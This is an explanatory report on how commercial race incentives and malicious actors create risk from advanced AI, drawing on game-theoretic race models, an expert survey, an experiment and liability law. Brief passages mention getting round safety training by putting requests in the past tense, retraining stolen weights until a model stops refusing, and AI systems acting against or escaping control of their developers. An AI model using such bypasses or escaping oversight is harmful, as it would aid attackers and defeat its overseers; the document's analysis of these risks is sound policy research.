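# Commercial Incentives and Malicious Actors as Sources of Risk from Advanced AI

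## The two sources of risk and how they are connected

Advanced artificial intelligence can lead to large-scale harm in two ways. A law-abiding company that means no harm may release a system, or come to rely on one, before anyone knows whether it is safe, because waiting costs money and rivals are close behind. Or someone who does mean harm may get hold of a capable system and use it to cause that harm. Better incentives for companies address the first risk, while barriers to access address the second. The two risks are connected because a company in a hurry may fail to guard a system that an attacker could not otherwise get.

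### Frontier models and the companies that sell them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a contract, write software and interpret a photograph, whereas a chess program can only play chess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how developers make one. They start with a network of simple processing units, in which the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. They then run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Later rounds of training refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. The finished weights are stored in a very large file, and anyone who has a copy can run the model and alter it.

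Compute is the chips and computing time used to train and run a model. The first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. They add that training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that at this rate the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. But copying the finished model file costs almost nothing.

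Most frontier developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so they can watch what customers do and close accounts. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and so give up that control.

In late 2026 the leading sellers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, with the Chinese company Moonshot close behind. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis on the day in October when Moonshot began selling that model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 points, Kimi 55, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 53 each. Kimi cost half as much to use as Opus 5.5. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. A month later Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed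 models on a different index from the same firm, designed for comparisons over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led by then. The best publicly available closed model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier and the score of Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, 177 days earlier, so a lead in this market lasts months.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion in August and described a fear that cheap open-weight models would ruin closed developers' margins. In October, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy compute in that filing. A company with obligations of that size has a strong reason to start selling its next product soon.

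Frontier models are also a dual-use technology, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI system for designing medicines and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX. These were only designs on a computer, and making the chemicals would be a separate task, but the researchers did not need a new system to generate the designs. A general-purpose model may not need even that one change, since the ability to find flaws in software helps both people who want to repair them and people who want to break in.

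### Haste and malice

Commercial pressure can create risk even when nobody intends harm. A lawful company may cut its tests short to meet a launch date, or it may test in good faith and still miss something, since results before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in use. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which rephrasing a harmful request, for example by putting it in the past tense, was enough to get round a model's safety training. Two economic ideas explain why a company might go ahead despite the risk. An externality is a harm to people outside an activity that the decision-maker's accounts leave out, as when a factory's smoke damages its neighbours' health. A development race is competition that rewards finishing first, so each developer gains by moving faster than its rivals, even if all of them would prefer a slower pace.

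Anthropic's share filing contains traces of both sources of risk. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company warned investors that its own technology could put humanity at risk. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the company also told them it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to improve AI.

A malicious actor is a person, group or state that uses AI to cause harm. (Some writers say "rogue actor", which in this report means the same thing and does not refer to an AI system acting on its own.) A lone individual has few resources and may lack the expertise for a serious attack, so a capable AI assistant could make a big difference. Criminal and terrorist groups have more resources and expertise. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to bring about the end of the world. Its members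 released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Hostile states already have scientists and money, and want AI for speed and scale, or want a rival's model for its own sake. An insider, such as an employee of a frontier developer, already has access that others must obtain.

AI systems that act against their developers are a third source of risk, which this report covers only where companies' rush to market makes it more likely.

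Some cases are hard to classify by intention. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a research team that publishes an AI system with biological skills, hoping to speed up medicine and save lives. If many teams could publish such a system, the least cautious one decides for everyone, no matter how many others judge the danger too great. That team is not malicious and may not be seeking profit, but its mistake gives malicious actors a system they can use.

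The division into two sources simplifies an older one. In 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues sorted catastrophic AI risks into four groups by cause: malicious use (intentional), an AI race (structural), organisational risks such as accidents and weak safety culture (accidental), and rogue AIs that people fail to control (internal). Commercial haste fits more than one of these groups. It belongs with the race, which includes armies as well as companies, but many of its effects are organisational. Hendrycks and colleagues also placed the leak or theft of an AI system under organisational risks, even though a thief acts on purpose. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They list competition among the market failures that make these risks hard to manage, rather than as a risk itself. That seems the better place for it, since competition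 harms people only through something else, such as an unsafe product or an unguarded file.

### What 272 experts judged in 2025

The broadest recent attempt to weigh the two sources against each other is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 specialists from 37 countries on 24 AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how their colleagues answered and why, and may then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds, from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk within their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to 2030. They did this once assuming that the world carries on as it is, and once assuming that companies and governments make "pragmatic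 and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5), business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |

Both risks tied with "dangerous capabilities", a category that covers harm by misuse, malfunction or accident, for the highest mean severity to two decimal places. The intervals around the two business-as-usual percentages overlap widely, so the study does not establish that weapons and cyberattacks are the more likely catastrophe.

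In these estimates, "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. A $100 billion loss is far less serious than a million deaths, and is an eighth of what Anthropic has committed to spend on compute. An expert who expected a very expensive wave of cybercrime but no deaths could correctly have placed points on the top level. The categories also don't match the two sources of risk exactly. "Competitive dynamics" covers rivalry between states as well as companies, and "weapons and cyberattacks" covers everything from a lone attacker to a national programme of autonomous weapons. Adding the figures together would be a mistake, because the same event might count under both.

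The estimates also depend on who answered. Only 68 panel members claimed expertise in competitive dynamics and 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, and people who study a danger may overrate it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the estimates as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. They note that forecasting tournaments have produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for far worse events, with a threshold of 800 million deaths in one case. They also report that the panel's estimates are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms, but this is loose agreement, since estimates of 20% and 2% would meet that standard.

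Ordinary efforts reduced the estimate for competitive dynamics by more than half between the two scenarios, leaving it well below the estimate for weapons and cyberattacks. A natural explanation is that rules can restrain companies more easily than they can restrain people who intend harm. This is what one would expect, but the study cannot confirm it because each expert was free to imagine a different set of measures.

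The panel was clearer about responsibility. For nearly all the risks, experts gave the developers of general-purpose AI a median rating of 4 or 5 out of 5, and gave governments, regulators and standards bodies much the same. Members of the public who are affected by AI but don't build or govern it got 2 or 3 for responsibility and 4 or 5 for vulnerability. Saeri and colleagues observe that aviation and medicine have the same gap between who is responsible and who is vulnerable, but that enforced standards and liability bridge it. For AI, they note, such mechanisms are new or missing. Governments have so far found it easier to act on malicious use than on rushed development. According to TechTarget, alarm over the hacking abilities of a new model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, led to a US executive order on voluntary early government access to new models.

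### From a hurried company to an attacker

Suppose a frontier developer is a few months ahead of its nearest rival and owes its suppliers a great deal of money. Its managers have to decide how well to protect its model weights. Good protection means fewer people with access, slower procedures and engineers working on security instead of the next model, and customers notice none of it. Bengio and colleagues note that a firm that invests heavily in reducing risk may fall behind one that puts speed first. Saeri and colleagues apply this point to securing weights, where the developer bears the expense while the safety benefits go to society at large.

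That is a little too strong, because the weights are among the most valuable things the company owns and it has good reason to keep a competitor from stealing them. The argument supports the weaker claim that the company will buy security up to the value of what it stands to lose itself, without counting the losses of an attacker's eventual victims. Under pressure, it may not buy even that much.

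If the model's weights get out, through a break-in, a bribed employee or carelessness, the company cannot recall the copy, see what it is being used for or close the user's account. The new owner can also train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues use poor cybersecurity as their example of a risk factor, a condition that makes harm more likely, because it helps malicious actors obtain a system. This claim is about what could happen and includes no estimate of how often it does.

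Someone who steals an AI model still needs the hardware to run it. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the model has 3 trillion parameters, the numbers set in training. At one byte each, they would fill three terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. A state could easily run a model this large and a well-funded criminal group probably could, but a lone individual would have to rent the machines or steal time on them.

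How much an attacker gains by stealing a model also depends on what was available anyway. If open-weight models trail the best public ones by about three months, stealing a public model gives roughly a three-month advantage over a free download, at least on Raschka's general measure of ability. For many attackers that would hardly be worth the trouble. But developers also hold unreleased models, which Bengio and colleagues say are more capable than the public ones, so a thief who reached them could be further ahead than the published scores indicate.

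Commercial haste can also lead to misuse more directly, without anyone stealing a model. A company may launch a model with weak safeguards, which an attacker can use by opening an account. Or it may publish the model's weights, which is lawful and benefits researchers and small firms, but also makes the weights available to anyone who wants them. Competition does not always stop companies from taking precautions. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025, after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The developers did this voluntarily, in a market that was already fiercely competitive.

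Malicious actors can also add to the commercial pressure on developers. If a hostile state steals a leading model, the developer that built it immediately loses much of its lead and has a new reason to hurry.

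## Why competing developers move faster than they would together

Two firms, A and B, are each about to finish an AI product. Each can test it properly or rush it out. The market is worth 100 units. If both firms test, or both rush, they split it evenly. If only one rushes, it reaches customers first and takes 80, leaving 20 for the other. Each firm that rushes also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which each firm would lose 100, whichever of them caused it.

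Each firm therefore loses an average of 10 if one firm rushes and 20 if both do. Subtracting these losses from the market shares gives the following payoffs, with A's first.

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 50, 50 | 10, 70 |
| A rushes | 70, 10 | 30, 30 |

If B tests, A earns 50 by testing and 70 by rushing. If B rushes, A earns 10 by testing and 30 by rushing. A earns 20 more by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both firms rush and earn 30 each, when they would have earned 50 each if both had tested.

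Economists call a game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Neither firm is reckless or misinformed. A firm that rushes takes business worth 30 from its rival and accepts an expected loss of 10 from disaster. It ignores the rival's loss of 40, which is the 30 in lost business plus 10 from the added danger. When both firms rush, their market gains cancel out but the added danger remains. People outside the two firms would also suffer losses, but the dilemma arises even if those losses are ignored.

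The heads of two frontier developers have described their own position in much the same terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, in which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if all his competitors joined. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. This is weak evidence of what either company would do, since an offer to slow down if everyone else does commits a company to nothing until the others agree. Their answers do match the game, in which each firm would prefer 50 to 30 but neither can get it alone.

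People inside a firm may deploy a dangerous AI system even if they care about what happens to humanity. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, gives the example of a person deciding whether to deploy the largest model yet built, who thinks there is a 1% chance that it threatens everyone. Calling off the project would badly damage this person's career. Someone who values humanity's future a great deal, but not a hundred times as much as that career, might go ahead. If others would deploy a similar model anyway, calling off the project seems to do even less to protect humanity.

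### How much safety a competitor gives up

Real developers have more than two options, since a firm can shorten its tests by a week or by six months. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models competitors who each choose how careful to be.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, *n* teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and picks a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. A safe success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the other teams. They call *e* "enmity". At *e* = 0, a team values a rival's safe success as much as its own, and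 at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Suppose a team lowers its safety level by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to it, because there is only something to win if the AI turns out safe. But the team would have won anyway 1/*n* of the time, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε for nothing. It stops cutting when the two effects balance:

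*s* × *e* / μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the team is completely safe. Otherwise, more teams and higher stakes both lower safety. A large μ raises safety, because the most skilled team then usually wins and skimping on precautions helps little.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Putting numbers into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

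| Teams | μ | Enmity | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to skip precautions, which it would not have if it thought itself average. When every team's capability is known, the strongest team always wins, but it takes fewer precautions if the runner-up is close behind. As the last two rows show, whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the other numbers.

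Having more competing teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

None of these percentages is a forecast, because nobody has measured μ or *e* for any real industry. The model also assumes that precautions always slow development and that the first AI determines the whole outcome. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) starts from a different constraint and reaches a similar result. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. When the same pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes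 to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, because a firm that drops out still faces the disaster its rivals may cause and gives up its chance of the profit.

### Gan's estimate of what racing costs

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, attaches dates and probabilities to the race. The model follows three companies through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The danger is a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI, so attacks by malicious actors are not part of it. At each moment the hazard, meaning the rate per month at which catastrophe strikes if it has not struck already, is

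λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

F is capability, which rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end, and dF/dt is how fast it rises. h(F) is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, which accumulates every month. k(F) is the danger of each step up to a stronger model with unknown properties, so it matters more when progress is fast. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. (In this last factor, e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity.) With Gan's numbers, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been.

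Slowing down therefore lets developers learn more about safety before they reach each level of capability, but it also keeps them at that level for more months, exposed to its danger. In Gan's baseline, the benefit of this knowledge outweighs the harm from longer exposure. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add danger, and even a common rule would not slow developers down.

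How much hazard must one more month of delay remove before it is worth accepting? For the three companies acting together, the answer is 0.25 percentage points of cumulative hazard, because all they lose by waiting is a month's discount on future profits. A company racing on its own account requires 8.3 points. The same discounting accounts for 0.25 of that. Another 0.5 arises because the company counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds, so a delay must do three times as much good before it pays. The remaining 7.5 is the contest for the prize, since a month's delay improves the rivals' odds of commercial leadership. In symbols, the racing company's threshold is

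N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of companies, r the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage from a month's head start, and π the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. At Gan's value for κ, a head start of one year multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

The three racing companies put half their compute into making models more capable and finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch the takeoff to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 5.8%. The rule is extreme, since it leaves only 0.06% of compute for capability research. If it could delay the end of the takeoff by no more than a year, the best achievable result would be 30 months and a 47% chance of catastrophe. In the paper's scenario where every company spends 25% of its compute on safety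 instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe is 53.6% if they race and 4.1% under a common rule.

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to the model rather than findings. Gan took both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with the number of companies and a 40% chance of catastrophe under a regulatory regime. Gan then set κ so that the companies would choose to race at exactly the 18-month pace. The model calculates the 69 months and the 5.8% that these figures are compared with, assuming also that compute doubles every six months, that the prize is half of what is at stake, and that the two kinds of danger contribute equally at full speed.

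The split between the contest and the shared hazard is just as sensitive. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability. If each company must first count all the hazard it adds, removing the contest closes only 39%. The two forces multiply each other, so there is no single correct share, and Gan also reports the average, 65%. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead of 75%, that average falls to 44%, and a common rule would bring the chance down to 3.8%.

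The calibration fails when the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes the companies choose to spend half their compute on research. A short takeoff concentrates the same total danger into fewer months, so getting through them faster avoids a lot of exposure. Companies still race in these takeoffs. With κ held at its baseline value and a takeoff of 9 or 12 months, they put 95% of their compute into research, the most the model allows.

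The fit also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%, though the figures are not strictly comparable because Gan's assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens and the surveys' do not. Gan's estimate of how much the contest matters does not apply for a reader who thinks the danger is that low.

Gan also considers what happens if only one of the three companies adopts the slow pace. Its rivals respond by cutting their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This 18-point drop is 27% of what the common rule would achieve. That is not trivial, since one company in three could not be expected to achieve much more than a third of the reduction. But the restrained company would finish about four years after its rivals. By the model's formula, its chance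 of winning the prize would fall from one in three to roughly one in eighty, so no board would approve the slow pace on commercial grounds.

According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when one company credibly commits to a more cautious pace, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, however, the response to a small act of restraint depends on a ratio that nobody has measured, the size of the prize relative to what a company keeps if it loses. With three companies, rivals slow down if the ratio is above three and speed up if it is below three. They do neither at exactly three, which is Gan's baseline.

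### An experiment with 338 players

Unlike real people, the players in these models calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them and asked each to run a company in a technological race. Their main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Players also earned points in each round: 1 each if both chose Safe, 2 each if both chose Unsafe, and 2.4 for the Unsafe player and 0.6 for the Safe one if they chose differently. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them. But a player who won or tied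 could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90%, depending on the group.

As in the two-firm game, a player gains by cheating a little, but both players do very badly if they cheat all the time. The temptation is clearest in a game of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, with the maximum risk of a setback at 90%. Two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step, runs a 10% risk of a setback and can expect about 99 points. If both choose Unsafe every time, they can expect about 7 points each.

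Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their prediction that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also predicted that a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict Unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% of the time at 90%, and their general attitude to risk made no significant difference.

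The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people had behaved in the first two groups. Its players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. The difference from each of the other groups is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant in the regressions that control for the players' characteristics.

The other player's choices did seem to matter. In a regression that controlled for a player's own last move and position, the odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled after the opponent had chosen it. This finding was exploratory, since the researchers looked for it only after their predictions had failed. The same association fell just short of significance in another regression, which was of the preregistered type and had a separate baseline for each pair.

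The evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives people to take risks, is weaker than the evidence for copying. The finding holds in the most detailed regression, but only for rounds in which both players had just chosen Safe. In the simpler regression, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Both findings are limited as evidence about companies. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot establish that competition caused the Unsafe choices. A setback hurt only the winner, whereas the danger in the models falls on everyone. The players were also mostly young adults earning a bonus of a few pounds. The experiment does add to the models a reason to doubt that a heavier private penalty is enough by itself, since raising the maximum from 60% to 90% had no detectable effect.

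### Customers, ruin and a comfortable lead

The argument that competition makes developers rush depends on its numbers, and its critics can be understood as disputing particular ones. In the two-firm game, a firm that rushes alone takes 80% of the market. If customers disliked hurried products and its share were only 55%, it would gain 5 from its rival but lose 10 to the risk of disaster, so it would do better to test. Whatever the other firm does, rushing is the better choice only if the lone rusher's share is above 60%. Below that threshold, competition among firms that customers can judge would favour the careful one.

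A commenter in the forum discussion *AI arms race* made a related point against the Armstrong model, arguing that developers have an incentive to be safe in at least some respects because their systems have to work in the real world. The commenter gave no data, but the argument is reasonable for faults that customers run into, since a company whose software assistant keeps deleting files will lose business. It is much less persuasive for a rare catastrophe that no customer has yet experienced, or for a theft of model weights that buyers would never hear about. A firm can therefore deserve its reputation for reliability and still take too much risk of a catastrophe or theft.

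A bad enough accident could also ruin the firm that causes it. In the two-firm game, a firm no longer gains by rushing once the disaster costs each firm more than 300, because a tenth of that outweighs the 30 gained in market share. A penalty that fell only on the firm at fault would have a lower threshold, deterring rushing at any expected cost above 20. Fear of ruin can therefore restrain a firm, provided that it has enough to lose and believes its own conduct makes the difference. The second condition is harder to meet. According to UChicago News's summary of the economists' argument, causing a catastrophe is bad for business, but the consequences reach every firm, whether or not it was responsible.

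A leader may also be far enough ahead to be cautious. The Armstrong model already includes this case. When all capabilities are known, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, so at full enmity a lead of 0.5 gives a safety level of one half, and a lead of 1 gives complete safety. The argument is sound, but it applies only while the lead lasts, and on Raschka's figures a lead among frontier developers lasts only months.

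### When shared danger makes restraint pay

The most serious objection is that the race may not be a prisoner's dilemma. In the two-firm game, each rush adds the same amount of danger, but perhaps one badly made system is enough to cause the disaster and a second adds no further risk. Suppose the chance of disaster is 40% if anyone rushes and zero if nobody does. Two firms that test still get 50 each. If only one rushes, it gets 40 and its rival gets −20. If both rush, they get 10 each. A firm will therefore do whatever it expects its rival to do, since testing gets it 50 rather than 40 if the rival tests, and rushing gets it 10 rather than −20 if the rival rushes.

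This game is called a stag hunt, and it has two stable outcomes, one good and one bad. A 2026 essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that the race to build superintelligence has this form for anyone who takes the danger seriously. Mutual restraint is stable when the chance of disaster exceeds W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the loss from a disaster, both measured against a world in which nobody builds the system. The threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

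Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma then depends on how the people in charge compare the two outcomes. One reader of the essay objected that a leader who expects superintelligence to end ageing might see winning as the difference between dying and living more or less forever. W could be very large for that leader, and the race would then be a prisoner's dilemma after all.

In both versions of the game, the firms choose once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and continuously adjust their speed, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g*. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with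 its rival's at rate β.

They compare two patterns of behaviour: racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, and pacing, in which level firms keep to the safety threshold and a leader may pause to let its rival catch up. Which of these can last depends on the "effective hazard", a single number that summarises how dangerous it is to race:

- Below (1 − *g*) × (α − β), racing can last and permanent pacing cannot.
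- From there up to (1 − *g*) × α, either can last.
- Above (1 − *g*) × α, pacing can last and racing cannot.

In one of the paper's examples, *g* is a half, α is 2 and β is 1, which puts the two boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between them, so either pattern can last. If the firms start level at the safety threshold, permanent pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm and permanent racing 0.345. Yet a firm with a small lead that slows down against a rival determined to race gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing at once. That small difference is enough to keep both firms racing, even though pacing would be better for both. Above the upper boundary, the danger is so great that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never will, so the racing pattern cannot last.

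So profit-seeking firms could restrain themselves without a regulator, and greater danger makes this easier. The disaster in this model costs the firms only their own profits, and counting any losses to the public would make pacing easier still. In Gan's model, by contrast, rivals adjust to a restrained company, but every company picks one research share for the whole takeoff and keeps to it, so none can slow down for a while to see whether the others follow, and speed up again if they don't. Gan lists this among the model's limits, and the bleak result for one company's restraint might be different if companies could change course during the race.

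But a firm can react only to progress it can see. Fudenberg and Koh find that when progress inside a company stays hidden until release, a firm can race in secret and build a lead that its rival discovers too late. In much of the range where pacing would otherwise last, it survives only if the delay between development and release is short enough. Information made things worse in Armstrong and colleagues' model because teams there choose a safety level only once, so a leader who learns that a rival is close behind can use this only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms that can change course can also use the information to match each other's restraint.

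To stop racing, developers also need some trust in each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that cannot restart once they stop, and a rival may be the kind that never stops. If each firm thinks this likely enough, both race until disaster strikes, even if neither is that kind. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race until disaster. At this level of trust, detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can at first make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop.

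A December 2025 model by Tan reaches the opposite conclusion about the effect of danger. Two developers each decide when to deploy AGI, and a catastrophe would hurt both, whoever deployed first. The harm therefore cancels out when each developer compares deploying first with waiting, leaving only the advantage of being first. A worse catastrophe does not deter them, and it widens the range of conditions in which they deploy even though the expected value, counting the risk, is negative. Fudenberg and Koh's developers face the same kind of shared loss, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that pauses lowers the danger to itself for as long as the pause lasts. If a rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, pausing does not reduce the danger, so the size of the catastrophe gives a developer no reason to wait.

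## Harm that developers do not pay for, and the use of liability and insurance

The two firms in the earlier example counted only what a disaster would cost them. Suppose it would also cost people outside the firms 1,000. Each firm that rushes raises the chance of a disaster by 10 percentage points, which adds an expected loss of 100 for outsiders. The firm still gains 20 by rushing because it does not pay for that loss.

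A firm with no rivals would also ignore the expected loss of 100 to outsiders. If A had the whole market to itself, its own expected loss from rushing would still be 10, so it would rush whenever an earlier launch was worth more than 10 to it. If outsiders' losses were also counted, the earlier launch would have to be worth more than 110 to justify rushing. Ending the race therefore removes only part of the problem. For instance, the common rule in Gan's model maximises the companies' joint payoff, so it leaves out losses that the companies don't bear.

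A firm pays for harm to outsiders only if someone can make it pay, and often no one can. When the damage is spread across a million people, each may lose too little to hire a lawyer. When it takes years to appear, the records and the company may no longer exist. Harm from AI is also hard to trace. A harmful answer may result from the training data, a later adjustment to the model, an application that another firm built on it, or the user's own request, and developers publish little about the first two. If someone pays to use a model and makes a fake sexual image of a real person, the developer earns money from the use while the person depicted suffers the distress.

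Customers do part of a court's work when the person who gets hurt is also the buyer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls these product accidents and sees little need for new intervention in them. The weakest incentives, on this account, concern catastrophic accidents to bystanders, who had no purchase to withhold. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject, though it did not fund the paper.)

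### When a firm cannot pay for the damage

The usual remedy for such an externality is liability, a legal duty to pay for the harm one causes. If A had to pay the whole 1,000 after a disaster caused by its rushing, its expected bill would be 100. Rushing would then lose A 80 on average, so it would test instead.

But suppose A can pay at most 150 before it goes bankrupt. The expected bill is then only 15, less than the 20 that A gains, so it still rushes. Liability would deter A only if it had more than 200 to lose. Lawyers call a firm in this position judgment-proof, because it cannot pay the full damages a court might award.

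The limit also affects which precautions are worth taking for A. A measure that halved the damage from 1,000 to 500 would save outsiders 500 but save A nothing, since A would pay 150 in either case.

In mid-2025, Trout asked whether the leading AI companies would be bankrupted by a liability of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers will cover for any one firm. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could clearly pay, but most of the start-ups could not. Trout was unsure about OpenAI, and thought that Anthropic, with annualized revenue of about $2 billion, might survive by raising more money.

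The estimate for Anthropic is already out of date. With annualized revenue above $65 billion in August 2026, the company would take in $20 billion in less than four months. But not all of that revenue would be available to victims, who would compete for it with suppliers to whom Anthropic has promised about $800 billion. Damage of $20 billion would also be small for a catastrophe, at a fifth of the threshold that Saeri and colleagues used. The biggest developers can now pay for much larger accidents than they could in 2025, but they remain judgment-proof against the worst ones. A company that expects the government to rescue it has even less reason to be careful, an effect that Trout calls charity hazard.

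### Negligence and strict liability

Under the ordinary American rule, an injured person has to prove that the developer was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury. This rule would work well in the two-firm game if a court could tell which firm had rushed, because only a firm that had rushed would be liable, and it would owe full damages.

Courts would struggle to decide what counts as reasonable care for a frontier model. A developer that ran every test its rivals run could reasonably call itself careful, even if all those tests miss the danger. It would also have little reason to invent a better test, because meeting the accepted standard frees it from liability.

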